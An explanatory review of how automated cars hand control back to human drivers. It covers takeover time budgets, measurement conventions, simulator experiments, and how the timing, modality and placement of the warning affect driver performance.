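# Adaptive interfaces for handing control back to drivers of automated cars: design rules from takeover experiments and the evidence behind them

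## How an automated car hands control back to the driver

In conditionally automated driving, the car does all the driving within set conditions, such as on a motorway in decent weather. The driver may read, type or watch a film but must be ready to take over. When the car approaches something it cannot handle, it issues a takeover request, usually a sound and a message on a display, and the driver has to resume control within seconds. Researchers have run experiments on these takeovers since the early 2010s, mostly in driving simulators. Some of this work now aims to develop adaptive interfaces, which change the timing, place or form of the request according to the situation or the driver's state. The alternative is an interface that issues the same request every time, which is simpler to build and test.

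### One handover, step by step

A car is driving itself at 100 km/h in the right-hand lane of a two-lane motorway while its driver reads, and a crash blocks the lane ahead. *Adaptive Time Budgets for Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transition* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2025) describes a simulator experiment at Delft University of Technology that recreated almost exactly this event, except that the drivers were doing a memory task instead of reading.

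The car's sensors detect the crash, but its software cannot steer around it. The crash is therefore the system boundary, the point beyond which the automation cannot drive. In the Delft set-up, the car asked the driver to take over 7 seconds before it would reach the crash, which is about 194 metres at 100 km/h. The request consisted of three beeps and the words "Please Take Over!" at the top left of the windscreen.

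The driver then acts in a fairly regular order, which Gold, Damböck and colleagues, in *Take over!*, recorded in 2013 with an eye tracker and cameras in a BMW simulator. The driver looks up from the tablet to the road, puts their hands on the wheel, and then makes the first deliberate steering or braking manoeuvre, ideally after glancing in the side mirror. In Delft, the manoeuvre was to pull out to the left, pass the crash and move back to the right, after which the driver returned control to the car.

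Kuehn, Vogelpohl and Vollrath timed these steps in *Takeover Times in Highly Automated Driving* with 60 drivers in a simulator, some of whom read newspaper articles or played Tetris on a tablet while the car drove at 120 km/h. After a heavily distracting drive, 90 percent of drivers had looked at the road within 3 to 4 seconds, had their hands on the wheel and feet on the pedals after 6 to 7, and had switched the automation off after 7 to 8. The first glances at the mirror and the speedometer, which the team took as a sign that drivers understood the traffic around them, took 12 to 15 seconds. These times describe the slow end of the group, and people hurry when they have less time, so they don't show that a 7-second warning would lead to crashes. Still, drivers can have both hands on the wheel before they know what is coming up behind them.

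The end of the handover is hard to define. Gruden, Tomažič and Jakus (2024) found in *Post-Takeover Proficiency in Conditionally Automated Driving* that speed and weaving settled 8 to 10 seconds after the takeover, while heart rate and skin conductance took longer. They also cite experiments in which drivers said "stable" aloud once they felt in full control, on average 11.5 to 28.7 seconds after taking over. By either measure, a driver given a 7-second warning will have avoided the crash or had it before their driving settles.

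*UN Regulation No. 157* (2023), which covers automated lane-keeping systems, requires the car to carry out a "minimum risk manoeuvre" if the driver does not take over. This can mean stopping, which is a fallback because a car stopped in a motorway lane is itself a hazard.

### Level 2 and Level 3

SAE, the engineering body whose scale the industry uses, sorts driving automation into six levels, from 0 to 5. At Level 2, the car steers and controls its speed, but the driver must supervise constantly. *Levels of Automation*, a chart from the US road safety agency NHTSA, summarizes this level as "You drive, you monitor." At Level 3, or conditionally automated driving, the car drives and the driver must be available to take over on request.

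The difference comes from what each system can be relied on to notice. UNECE's *UN Regulation No 171* (2024), the international rules for Level 2 systems, reserves driver disengagement for Level 3 and above, because only those systems, by definition, manage every situation reasonably expected within their operating conditions without the driver's input. A Level 2 system may not recognise a hazard, and then it makes no takeover request. The levels also describe roles rather than behaviour. The person reading in the Level 3 car is doing what the design allows, but a driver who stops watching the road while a lower-level system is engaged is still the driver, and a negligent one, under SAE's *J3016_202104 Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021).

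Such cars remain rare. According to Autohaus' *Autonome Auto-Zukunft*, Mercedes and BMW have dropped Level 3 for now. *L3级自动驾驶系统须配驾驶人接管监测* (蔺, 2026) reports that two Chinese models won conditional approval in 2025.

### Time budget, takeover time and buffer

Three quantities describe the sequence. The time budget runs from the request to the system boundary, on the assumption that the car keeps its speed and lane. Takeover time runs from the request to the driver's first deliberate control input. What remains is the takeover buffer, the time left for the manoeuvre itself:

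takeover buffer = time budget − takeover time

The time budget is calculated for a constant speed, so a driver who brakes has more time than the formula gives. This is one reason hurried drivers brake.

Gold and colleagues gave one group of drivers a time budget of 5 seconds and another group 7 seconds. The first deliberate steering input came after an average of 2.27 seconds with the short budget and 3.65 seconds with the long one, leaving buffers of about 2.7 and 3.4 seconds for the manoeuvre. Of the two extra seconds, nearly 1.4 went into a later start and only 0.6 into the manoeuvre. The split was closer to even for drivers who braked. The groups were small (15 and 13 drivers in the analysis), so the exact split is unreliable, but the direction matters to anyone designing a warning because takeover time increases with the budget.

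Experimenters measure takeover time afterwards from a recording, but a car has to choose the time budget before the driver responds. Any scheme that fits the budget to the driver therefore has to predict how long the driver will take.

### Where the clock stops

Nearly all researchers measure takeover time from the takeover request, but they differ on when it ends. The international standard ISO 21959 refers to the start of manual driving. In *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, a review of 100 papers, Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2026) found that researchers interpret that phrase in two ways. Some stop timing when the driver is physically ready, with a hand on the wheel or a thumb on a button. Others wait until the driver deliberately steers or brakes.

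Gold and colleagues counted a driver's input as deliberate once it reached 2 degrees of steering wheel angle or 10 percent of brake pedal travel. Below those limits, they reasoned, steering only steadies the car and braking hardly slows it. Many later experimenters adopted the rule, but many did not. In *Towards standardized metrics for measuring takeover performance in conditionally automated driving*, Cao, Zhou and colleagues reviewed 71 studies and listed ten different end points for timing a takeover, with steering thresholds from 0.25 to 10 degrees and brake thresholds from 0.036 to 10 percent. Among these studies, 25 papers timed the first manoeuvre, 14 timed the return of a hand or foot to the controls, and 30 timed the moment when the driver switched the automation off.

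Button presses are common in recent work too. In *Your Interface, Your Control*, Gomaa, Engel and colleagues (2025) timed the press of a red button on the steering wheel. *DeepTake* (2020) describes a system for predicting driver behaviour that relied on a press of two buttons at once. In one experiment, Kuehn and colleagues counted any touch of the brake pedal as switching the automation off, but only a press beyond 10 percent as braking, because some drivers tapped the pedal just to turn off the automation.

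Liang and colleagues preferred the deliberate input partly because earlier experiments had found that the time drivers take to become physically ready barely changes from one scenario to another, probably because reaching for the wheel is close to a reflex. If that is right, a button press could miss many of the differences that an experiment on warnings is meant to detect, since two displays might produce equally quick presses but quite different decisions.

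This mixture also affects pooled data. *Predicting Driver Takeover Time in Conditionally Automated Driving* (2021) describes a statistical model fitted to 519 average takeover times from earlier experiments, with braking, steering and button presses all counting as the takeover. In the model, a difference in how two laboratories timed the takeover then appears as a difference between their drivers. The term "takeover time" also varies in meaning. *Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles*, a study with real cars, uses it for the interval between the driver taking over and the collision, which is roughly the takeover buffer as defined above. In a table of takeover times, a long interval from that study would be misread as a slow takeover, when it means the driver had more time to spare.

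### The usual experiment

Most of the evidence comes from simulator experiments in which a volunteer does a non-driving task while the car drives itself. The experimenter then stages a hazard that triggers a request to take over.

Gold and colleagues put 32 BMW employees in a simulated automated car travelling at 120 km/h on a three-lane motorway and gave them a visual search task on a tablet or in the centre console. They told participants the system was flawless and needed no watching. A car in front hid an accident from view and swerved away just as the takeover request sounded, so that nobody could spot the obstacle early. Each participant faced this once, about 14 minutes into the drive. Another 17 people drove the same route by hand for comparison.

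Giving each person only one takeover request preserves the surprise but yields only one data point per volunteer, so some studies repeat the request. Kuehn and colleagues gave each driver five scenarios. The Delft team gave each of 57 participants nine, in varied order and after a ten-minute practice drive, with the request arriving at a random moment 30 to 60 seconds after the automation took over. Repetition yields much more data and allows comparisons within the same person, but participants then know that another request is less than a minute away, unlike someone who has been reading for an hour on a real motorway. The Delft team lists learning across trials among its study's limitations.

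Experimenters use artificial tasks to load the driver by a known amount. In the Delft memory task, a blue box changes position and the driver presses a button whenever it returns to where it was a set number of steps earlier. A larger number makes the task harder. Gomaa and colleagues had people search for an L among rotated Ts or type city names. Their simulator was three 55-inch screens around a car seat. Their participants averaged about 25 years old in one experiment and 27 in the other, a narrow age group among people who buy expensive cars.

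Kuehn and colleagues also simulated perfect automation, in which every takeover request was correct and no boundary was missed. This keeps the experiment controlled but leaves out false alarms, and drivers who have had several may well respond differently. *PADA-AD Test* proposes a standardised simulator procedure for assessing takeovers, which would at least reduce differences between laboratories.

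### What the experiments measure

Takeover time measures how quickly the driver takes over. Researchers need other measures for takeover quality, which is how safely and smoothly the driver handles the car afterwards. The most intuitive is the minimum time to collision. Time to collision is the gap to the obstacle divided by the speed at which the gap is closing, so a car travelling at 100 km/h, 56 metres from a stationary wreck, has about 2 seconds. Experimenters record the lowest value between the takeover request and the end of the evasive manoeuvre. Peak braking and the largest steering angle show how violent the manoeuvre was, and the variation in the car's position in its lane shows how well the driver steadied it.

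These measures can conflict. A driver who brakes hard may keep a comfortable minimum time to collision, but the braking is unpleasant, perhaps dangerous, for everyone behind. A short takeover time doesn't guarantee a good takeover either. In Gold and colleagues' experiment, drivers given 5 seconds' warning acted sooner than those given 7, yet three of them made needless full stops or swerved onto the hard shoulder. Accelerations averaged 6.81 m/s² in the 5-second group, against 2.89 for people who had been driving manually throughout. With 7 seconds the figures were 5.67 and 1.78, so even with the longer warning, distracted drivers had much higher accelerations than manual drivers.

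Missed takeover requests should be counted separately from takeover times. In one of Gomaa and colleagues' experiments, the car stopped itself if the driver didn't press the button, and the software logged a code instead of a time. Because the mean takeover time includes only drivers who responded, it can be short even for a warning that drivers often miss.

Researchers also measure effort, usually with the NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX), a questionnaire with six scales: mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, performance, effort and frustration. Gomaa and colleagues had participants answer it aloud after every takeover, while the car drove on to the next one. The questionnaire records how people felt, which matters because they can refuse to use the product, but a driver can feel calm while missing a car in the blind spot.

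### What an interface could adapt

An adaptive interface can vary when the takeover request comes, where it appears and what form it takes. For timing, Gomaa and colleagues compared 4, 8 and 12 seconds. The message can appear on a head-up display, in the driver's line of sight to the road, or on a head-down display, which the driver must look away from the road to read. Its form includes the modality (sound, light or vibration), the wording and how insistent it is.

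An adaptive interface might respond to the car's surroundings, the urgency of the handover and the state of the driver. Heavy traffic leaves fewer gaps to steer into, and a crash in the lane calls for a different handover than the end of the road approved for automated driving. The driver's state, which includes what the driver is doing, where they are looking and how tired they are, matters most and is the hardest to assess.

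Of the three, timing is the one designers control least. UN Regulation 157 distinguishes planned events, such as a motorway exit known from the start of the trip, from unplanned ones, such as roadworks or a load falling off a lorry. For an exit, designers can have the car request a takeover as early as they like. For a fallen load, the range of the sensors limits how early the car can warn the driver, and a 12-second warning at 100 km/h requires recognising the obstacle from 333 metres away.

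## How much warning time drivers need

Longer warnings require sensors with a longer range, which is justified only if drivers use the extra seconds. In most experiments, drivers who get a short warning act fast and handle the car roughly, while drivers who get a longer one start later and drive more smoothly. The effect of 30- or 60-second warnings is less certain. Some researchers expect drivers to mistake such an early request for a false alarm, or to go back to their film and forget about it.

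Takeovers are rougher with short warnings because a driver who looks up from a tablet needs to take in the traffic before choosing a manoeuvre. Drivers who haven't yet done so brake, which slows the car whatever is in the next lane and gives them more time to look. Gold and colleagues interpreted the braking in their experiment this way. With 7 seconds' warning, their drivers braked less, steered more, and checked their mirrors and blind spots more often than with 5.

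### The 7-second convention

Takeover researchers most often use a time budget of seven seconds. In the Delft doctoral thesis *Adaptive Takeover Time Budgets in Conditionally Automated Driving*, Liang (2026) credits the figure to Gold and colleagues and lists several later experiments that adopted it. The original results are less reassuring than the figure's wide use suggests.

Drivers given 7 seconds' warning braked 3.10 seconds after the request on average, compared with 2.06 seconds for those given 5. The timing of their first steering input also varied more, with a standard deviation of 1.33 seconds compared with 0.66. Peak accelerations were lower with the longer warning, but the groups were small and the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.419), so the experiment left open whether 7 seconds was better than 5 on this measure. The gap between automated and manual drivers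 was statistically significant at both warning times.

Gold and colleagues did not call 7 seconds sufficient. They wrote that the effects of automation were still observable with that much warning and needed further investigation. Only a minority of drivers in either group looked over their shoulder before changing lanes. The middle lane was empty, but the team noted that a car in the blind spot could have led to accidents in both groups. Seven seconds entered the literature as the better of the two warning times tested, and the experiment could not show whether 8 or 10 seconds would have been better still.

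Other researchers have since doubted the 7-second figure. A review by Liang and colleagues cites Eriksson and Stanton's judgement that 7 seconds may not meet the needs of most drivers in real takeovers, and Tanshi and Söffker's finding that it is too long at 80 km/h but suitable between 100 and 130 km/h. The speed effect is probably partly physical. A car braking at 6 m/s² stops in the distance it would otherwise travel in 1.9 seconds at 80 km/h and 3.0 seconds at 130 km/h, so 7 seconds leaves less slack at the higher speed. Liang and colleagues also report that Mercedes-Benz gave its drivers 10 seconds on the road.

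### Comparisons at other budgets

Huang and Pitts (2022), in *Takeover requests for automated driving*, compared 4 and 7 seconds with 24 students aged 20 to 29. The simulated car drove at 60 mph (97 km/h) in the middle lane of three until roadworks blocked it. Cars were following in both neighbouring lanes, one about a second behind and the other about three, and the driver had to move into the lane with more room. Takeover times were almost identical, at 1.75 seconds with the short budget and 1.79 with the long one, and drivers began to change lanes at the same moment, about 2.9 seconds after the request. Peak acceleration fell from 11.23 to 10.67 m/s², a statistically reliable difference of about 5 percent. (These figures exceed what a road car's tyres can normally deliver. The formula combines the hardest braking with the hardest sideways acceleration even if they came at different moments,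 so the comparison means more than the absolute values.)

Gold and colleagues found a different pattern, with the first deliberate input coming about 0.8 seconds later when drivers had the longer time budget. The most likely explanation is practice. Gold's drivers faced one surprise, whereas each student met the same roadworks 28 times, about two minutes apart, with a signal that also indicated which lane to take, so the students had little left to decide. A 7-second recommendation based on such practised drivers is probably somewhat low for someone who has never had a takeover request.

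*Multimodal Takeover Request Displays for Semi-automated Vehicles* (2021) describes an experiment in which 24 people played an online game while the car drove. A very short warning of 3 seconds produced the fastest reactions and a high perceived workload.

*The Effects of Lead Time of Take-Over Request and Nondriving Tasks* (Wan and Wu, 2018) tested the widest range of warning times, at 3, 6, 10, 15, 30 and 60 seconds. Huang and Pitts present 10 seconds as the minimum that Wan and Wu recommend, while Liang and colleagues describe it as an acceptable compromise between a safe takeover and an efficient one. Both descriptions are consistent with takeovers becoming safer as warning time increased to about 10 seconds and improving little beyond that.

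Wu and colleagues tested warning times of 3, 7, 11 and 15 seconds at 60 km/h in a 2024 experiment that the Delft review also covers. Mean takeover time was 2.07 seconds with 3 seconds' warning, 2.98 with 7, 3.47 with 11 and 3.08 with 15. With the shortest warning, the average driver had less than a second left when they first made a meaningful control input, compared with nearly 12 seconds with the longest. Wu and colleagues recommended 15 seconds.

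### What researchers tested and what they recommended

Liang and colleagues collected eleven experiments on fixed time budgets, by Gold, Mok, Melcher, Körber, Clark and Feng, Wan and Wu, Du, Dogan, Huang and Pitts, Shahini, and Wu, most of them with colleagues. The takeover times below are measured up to the driver's first deliberate steering or braking input, so the figures for Gold's drivers are lower than their steering times.

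| Experiment | Speed (km/h) | Budgets tested (s) | Takeover time (s) | Budget recommended (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gold and colleagues, 2013 | 120 | 5, 7 | 2.10, 2.89 | 7 or more |
| Mok and colleagues, 2015 | 72 | 2, 5, 8 | not reported | 5 |
| Melcher and colleagues, 2015 | 100 | 10 | 3.5 (median) | 10 |
| Körber and colleagues, 2016 | 120 | 7 | 1.91 to 4.28 | more than 7 |
| Clark and Feng, 2017 | 72 | 4.5, 7.5 | 2.07, 1.91 | 7.5 |
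| Wan and Wu, 2018 | not reported | 3, 6, 10, 15, 30, 60 | about 2.0 to 3.0 | 10 |
| Du and colleagues, 2020 | 130 | 4, 7 | about 1.5 to 3.5 | 7 |
| Dogan and colleagues, 2021 | 110 | 4, 8 | 2.28, 2.80 | 8 |
| Huang and Pitts, 2022 | 97 | 4, 7 | 1.75, 1.79 | 7 |
| Shahini and colleagues, 2023 | 64 | 5, 8, 10 | 2.05, 2.45, 2.60 | 8 or more |
| Wu and colleagues, 2024 | 60 | 3, 7, 11, 15 | 2.07, 2.98, 3.47, 3.08 | 15 |

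The recommendations run from 5 to 15 seconds. Liang and colleagues attribute this range to differences in drivers, scenarios, speed and distance, and to the lack of an agreed measure of a good takeover. The recommendation also depends on which time budgets were tested. Nine of the eleven experiments compared more than one budget, and in six of those the longest was the one recommended. The six include all five experiments that tested only two budgets, but just one of the four that tested three or more, the one by Wu and colleagues. So a recommendation of 7 or 8 seconds often comes from an experiment that did not test 10. The most common measures also favor longer budgets, because more time rarely makes a collision or a hard swerve more likely.

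The time budgets that experimenters choose to test also affect a figure that designers might copy. For ten of these experiments (Mok's gave no takeover times), Liang and colleagues subtracted the average takeover time from the recommended budget. The mean buffer was 6.00 seconds and the mean takeover time was 2.65, and they suggest that the optimal buffer can be two to three times the takeover time. But Wu and colleagues' 15-second recommendation contributes a buffer of almost 12 seconds, and without it the mean drops to 5.3. The rule would have been different if Wu and colleagues had tested no budget longer than 11 seconds.

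### Can a warning be too long?

The Delft review proposes that takeover outcomes follow an inverted U as the time budget grows. If the budget is much shorter than the time a driver needs, the takeover goes badly. Longer budgets improve safety and comfort up to a peak. Beyond the peak, the driver's skill limits further safety gains, while the takeover becomes inefficient and the experience worse, so the overall outcome slowly declines.

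The review's abstract presents this relationship as a finding of the synthesis, but the discussion section calls it a hypothesis and describes the experiments that would test it. Liang's thesis also calls it "hypothetical" in a section heading. No one has fitted the curve to data, and the evidence is stronger for some parts of it than for others.

The rise is well supported. The levelling off is supported more loosely, mainly by Wan and Wu's results above 10 seconds. There is little evidence for the fall. Liang and colleagues cite Huang and Pitts for the danger that drivers take an early request for a false alarm, but Huang and Pitts never gave anyone more than 7 seconds. They raised the danger in their discussion, drawing on older research into warnings whose timing didn't match the urgency of the situation. Mok and colleagues' choice of 5 seconds over 8 fits a plateau as well as a decline.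 Yin and Pan's results, also in the review, count against a fall, since older people in their experiment preferred 45 seconds to 15.

Whether the curve turns down at all depends partly on what the outcome score includes. A score built from collisions and accelerations would probably flatten out, but one that also counts comfort, efficiency and drivers' patience could fall. How steeply it fell would depend on the weights, which Liang and colleagues would leave to design goals or drivers' preferences. Two design teams could therefore disagree about the best time budget for the same takeovers without either being wrong.

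The concern about false alarms may still be right. Simulator sessions in which every request is real can't settle it. Testing it would take longer sessions in which some requests turn out to be unnecessary.

The review also suggests that the curve might shift with takeover time, since drivers seem to prefer longer buffers when they take longer to respond. This claim rests on the same table, which records researchers' recommendations, not drivers' preferences. Across the ten usable experiments, the correlation between takeover time and buffer is only about 0.2, and it disappears when Wu and colleagues' 15-second value is excluded. These data don't establish the idea, though it is reasonable, because people respond more slowly in hard situations and need to manoeuvre more carefully.

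### Why the average driver is a poor guide

Most of the takeover times above are averages, but a time budget has to work for slow drivers too. Takeover times are right-skewed, with most drivers fairly close together and a few much slower. Eriksson, Petermeijer and colleagues point to this long tail in *Rolling out the red (and green) carpet*, warning that a design for the average driver excludes a large part of the driving population. In one simulator study by Eriksson and Stanton, summarised by the trade publication EE World, 26 drivers took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds to resume control. There was no hazard on the road, and drivers take longer without time pressure, so the slowest driver might well have been quicker with a crash ahead. Still, the range gives some idea of how far individual drivers can be from the average.

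Körber and colleagues' experiment allows a worked example. In dense traffic, their younger drivers, who had no other task, took over after 3.52 seconds on average, with a standard deviation of 1.17 seconds. Suppose that individual times follow a lognormal distribution, meaning that their logarithms follow the familiar bell curve. This is a common choice for reaction times, though it is an assumption here. The logarithm then has a variance of

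σ² = ln(1 + (1.17 / 3.52)²) ≈ 0.105, so σ ≈ 0.324,

and a mean of

μ = ln(3.52) − σ²/2 ≈ 1.206.

The median driver takes e^1.206, or about 3.3 seconds, to respond. Ninety-five percent of drivers respond within e^(1.206 + 1.645 × 0.324), about 5.7 seconds, and 99 percent within e^(1.206 + 2.326 × 0.324), about 7.1 seconds. About one driver in a hundred would use up a 7-second budget before starting the manoeuvre. An ordinary bell curve with the same mean and standard deviation would underestimate that share, at roughly one in 700.

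Drivers need to start the manoeuvre well before the boundary, however. According to the Delft review, Li, Wang and colleagues tested buffers of 3 to 6 seconds and found that 4 seconds was the shortest that kept collisions below their chosen limit. With a 7-second budget, only drivers who take over within 3 seconds have that buffer. On the lognormal assumption, that is about 37 percent of Körber's group. Giving 95 percent of the group the same buffer would take 9.7 seconds, with 5.7 for the takeover and 4 for the buffer. Even this may be too little, because drivers tend to start later when they have more time, although those who brake early gain some back. Körber and colleagues concluded that drivers need more than 7 seconds.

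Small experiments are likely to miss the rare drivers who respond very slowly. If one driver in a hundred is dangerously slow, a group of 13, like Gold's 7-second group, has about an 88 percent chance of not including one. Researchers can therefore see every participant avoid the obstacle and still recommend a warning time that would regularly be too short across a fleet of cars.

A fixed budget of 10 seconds or more would protect most of the slowest drivers, but it would give the median driver far more time than they need, and the car's sensors can't always detect a hazard that far ahead. These drawbacks are a reason to compute a budget for each takeover. The lognormal calculation also shows that this method has to be accurate for the slowest drivers, whose takeover times are the hardest to predict.

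### An early notice, then the request

A car can also warn the driver in two stages, first with an alert to pay attention and a few seconds later with a takeover request. The alert lets the driver find the hazard and put down a phone before having to take control.

Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2021), in *Optimal Time Intervals in Two-Stage Takeover Warning Systems*, looked for the best gap between an early notice and the request to take over. Their 32 participants, aged 19 to 26, played Tetris on a smartphone while the simulated car drove at 100 km/h in the middle of three lanes. A loudspeaker said "attention please" and then, always 7 seconds before the obstacle, "take over please". Each driver experienced gaps of 3, 5, 7 and 9 seconds, so the notice came 10 to 16 seconds before the obstacle. Afterwards they rated the gap on a 15-point scale, where 8 meant just right, higher scores meant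 too short and lower scores meant too long.

| Gap between notice and request (s) | Hands on wheel, after the notice (s) | Takeover time, after the request (s) | Peak acceleration (m/s²) | Rating of the gap (8 = just right) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3.30 | 1.52 | 1.53 | 9.7 |
| 5 | 3.64 | 1.15 | 1.62 | 7.5 |
| 7 | 4.37 | 1.25 | 1.48 | 7.1 |
| 9 | 5.39 | 1.52 | 1.61 | 4.9 |

Drivers preferred gaps of 5 and 7 seconds and found them the most useful. With a 3-second gap, the average driver's hands reached the wheel after the request had sounded, and drivers reported understanding the situation less well than with 5 seconds. Zhang and colleagues concluded that 5 seconds was best overall. They attributed the slower takeovers at 9 seconds to drivers' attention wandering back to other things. That is plausible, but a driver who has already studied an empty road for 9 seconds may simply see no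 reason to hurry.

Peak acceleration did not change with the gap, and nobody crashed. The hazards were stationary, there was no other traffic, and 7 seconds after the request was plenty, so the experiment provides little evidence about whether the notice makes a difficult takeover safer. The takeover times are also shorter than they would be by the measure used elsewhere, because they are counted from the request. Counted from the notice, which served part of the purpose of a single request in other experiments, these drivers took between 4.5 and 10.5 seconds. Zhang and colleagues also sorted drivers by neuroticism and advised longer gaps for the more neurotic half, who understood the situation less well when the gap was 3 seconds. The evidence for this is thin because the difference between the halves depended on a median split of 32 people. A car would also need a way to assess its driver's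 personality.

Since every driver in that experiment heard a notice, it can't show whether two stages work better than one. Zhang and colleagues cite earlier work that found better takeovers, better awareness and less stress with two stages than with one. *When there is no rush to take over* (2026) compares single requests with a three-stage design (information, warning, command) for motorway exits. With the staged version, the 32 drivers looked at the road sooner, responded faster, trusted the car more and reported less mental workload. The benefit was largest for drivers who didn't start to take over until the command, which suggests that the early stages helped even people who seemed to ignore them.

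Exits suit this approach because the notice can come very early. Tan and Zhang tested twelve warning times between 6 and 60 seconds for leaving a motorway, with 31 participants in a supervised online experiment. Warnings of 16 to 60 seconds gave drivers a better understanding of the situation when they resumed control, though an online experiment can't measure how well people then drive. According to *Analyzing Driver Strategy for Scheduled Takeovers*, drivers given a full minute of warning may misjudge how urgent the situation has become and take risks. That study tested four staged designs meant to convey the growing urgency.

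An early notice helps only if the driver acts on it. *Exploring the timing of disengagement from nondriving related tasks* describes planned takeovers in which a warning came before the request. Drivers who put their task aside early took over as well as they would have without one. Others were slower, and some of them were also less safe. Drivers often kept thinking about the task after their eyes and hands had left it, so a driver who is looking at the road with both hands on the wheel may still be thinking about an email.

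## Where and in what form the request is shown

A driver still thinking about an email has to notice the request, look back at the road and choose a manoeuvre. The modality of the request largely determines whether the driver notices it, and the position of any visual message determines where the driver looks next. The content, which can range from a bare alarm to a recommended lane, affects what the driver then does.

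Experimenters often change two of these at once, which makes their results hard to interpret. For example, adding an icon to a beep introduces a second modality and gives the driver something new to work out, so either change could explain a slower takeover.

### Sight, sound and vibration

People see fine detail only in the central 5 degrees or so of their field of view, roughly the width of three fingers held at arm's length. A driver therefore has to look at a written message to read it, and may not notice it while looking at a phone. Sound and seat vibration reach drivers wherever they are looking. *A Review of Methods for Predicting Driver Take-Over Time* likewise notes that visual signals lose much of their effect when the non-driving task already occupies the eyes.

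*The effects of takeover request modalities on highly automated car control transitions* (Yoon, Kim and Ji, 2019) compared requests by sight, sound and vibration in a simulator. Drivers had no other task, talked on the phone, used a smartphone or watched a video. *Effects of User Interfaces on Take-Over Performance* (Kim, van Egmond and Happee, 2021), a review of 25 simulator studies, lists the video watchers' average takeover times for all seven combinations of these signals. It also lists times from an experiment by Politis and colleagues in which drivers played a game on a tablet. Both experiments measured takeover time to a button press rather than to the first steering or braking input.

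| Request | Hands on wheel, video (s) | Button press, video (s) | Button press, tablet game (s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sight | 1.84 | 2.42 | 6.91 |
| Sound | 1.61 | 2.23 | 2.24 |
| Vibration | 1.64 | 2.18 | 2.85 |
| Sight and sound | 1.30 | 1.97 | 2.12 |
| Sound and vibration | 1.30 | 2.05 | 2.32 |
| Sight and vibration | 1.54 | 1.88 | 2.37 |
| All three | 1.26 | 1.95 | 2.21 |

Among the video watchers, response times to the fastest and slowest requests differed by less than 0.6 seconds on either measure. The tablet players took more than twice as long to respond to the purely visual request as to any other. With a 7-second budget, the average player given that request would have pressed the button a tenth of a second before the boundary. A game probably holds the eyes more than a film does, though the simulators and drivers also differed. Naujoks and colleagues found a similar gap among 16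 drivers reading magazines, who put their hands on the wheel 6.19 seconds after a visual request and 2.29 seconds after a visual request with sound.

The video figures also make the visual request look more effective than it was during other tasks. Some of Yoon and colleagues' drivers failed to take over at all when the request was only visual and they were on a phone call or using a smartphone.

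Once the request includes a sound or a vibration, the combination of signals matters much less, and adding more signals doesn't always make drivers faster. In an experiment by Roche and colleagues that Kim and colleagues include, drivers took control 3.24 seconds after a sound alone and 4.61 seconds after a sound with a visual signal. Van den Beukel and colleagues also found a delay, though a smaller one, when they added an icon, and attributed it to the time drivers needed to process the icon.

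Wang, Wang and Cui (2025), in *Research on Multimodal Human-Machine Interface for Takeover Request of Automated Vehicles*, compared takeover requests with and without sound. Their 30 drivers, aged 18 to 50, watched a television series on a phone while a simulated car drove through a city at 50 km/h. Seven seconds before a hazard, such as a pedestrian on a crossing, the car issued a request that combined at least two of a dashboard message, a spoken instruction to take over immediately, and a vibrating seat back. Drivers reacted in an average of 0.99 seconds to all three together, 1.43 to the message and speech, 1.54 to speech and vibration, and 2.82 to the message and vibration, the only combination without sound. With that combination, 8 of 28 takeovers failed, compared with 5 of 86 for the other three combined, and 10 of the 28 came within a second of a collision.

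This conflicts with the table above, where drivers responded to sight and vibration about as quickly as to other pairs of signals. The vibration may explain the difference, because it came from a massage cushion and drivers could have been slow to recognise it as a warning. The sound was also a complete spoken sentence, so removing it removed the instruction.

Wang and colleagues also conclude that vibration makes drivers brake harder, but the evidence is weak. Drivers braked harder after a request that combined sound and vibration than after one that combined sight and sound, but they braked most gently after the request that used all three, including the same vibration. The paper reports a p-value of 0.011 for the overall test, but the printed statistic, F(3, 110) = 0.661, corresponds to a p-value of about 0.58.

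*Multimodal Displays for Take-over in Level 3 Automated Vehicles* (2019) describes an experiment that added different sounds to a text message while drivers played a game. Speech and earcons, which are short abstract tone patterns, gave the best performance and acceptance. Spearcons, which are spoken phrases sped up until they barely sound like words, came last.

### Where the visual message appears

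A message on the instrument panel draws the driver's eyes down when they should be turning to the road. A head-up display avoids this. In a simulator study by Xu and colleagues, drivers with a head-up display looked at the hazard sooner after the request.

But people can look straight at something and fail to see it because their attention is elsewhere, which psychologists call inattentional blindness. *Inattentional Blindness with Augmented Reality HUDS* (De Oliveira Faria and Gabbard, 2025) reviews the evidence on head-up displays, much of it from aviation. In a NASA study, pilots responded more slowly to an aircraft taxiing onto their runway with a head-up display than with conventional instruments, and two of the eight pilots never noticed it. The two displays also differed in format, so Wickens and Long repeated the comparison with identical symbols and again found slower responses with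 the head-up display.

Cockpit results may not carry over to cars. Pilots mostly look out at clouds and open sky, and their displays often trace the runway, while a car's display usually shows text or icons in front of busy traffic. The effect also seems to need an unexpected event. A takeover request warns the driver that something is wrong, which should make a crash ahead easier to notice, but it doesn't prepare the driver for a motorcycle in the next lane.

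Shi, Chai and colleagues (2024), in *Effects of various in-vehicle human–machine interfaces on drivers’ takeover performance*, compared three places for the visual part of the request. Thirty students aged 19 to 23 played Tetris on a phone while the simulated car drove at 90 km/h in the middle lane of three towards a broken-down vehicle, with 7 seconds' warning. Every request combined two beeps with a visual signal, which was either a message on the instrument panel, a message on a head-up display projected onto the windscreen, or coloured light from LED strips to the left, to the right and below the driver's view. Drivers could take in the lights while looking at the road, because peripheral vision is good at noticing changes even though it is poor at reading. The gaze figures below are shares of the 7 seconds after the request.

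| Place | Takeover time (s) | Gaze on the road | Gaze on the message | Gaze on the broken-down vehicle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instrument panel | 2.69 | 64.1% | 4.8% | 21.7% |
| Head-up display | 2.67 | 64.3% | 7.6% | 16.7% |
| Lights at the edge of vision | 2.45 | 68.4% | 0.4% | 20.1% |

The head-up display saved no time compared with the instrument panel. Drivers looked at it for longer, about half a second rather than a third of a second, and spent about a third of a second less looking at the vehicle they had to avoid. Shi and colleagues interpret this as an "attention tunnel" and urge caution with head-up displays. Their data support a milder conclusion, since gaze shares can't show whether drivers missed anything, and peak acceleration was about the same for all three display locations.

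Drivers took over about 0.24 seconds sooner with the lights at the edge of their vision than with the instrument panel, a difference of 6 metres at 90 km/h. The lights helped only when they also showed which lanes were free. Without that information, the beeps were probably enough. The drivers were young students, and the team notes that older people rely more on central vision, so the lights might help them less.

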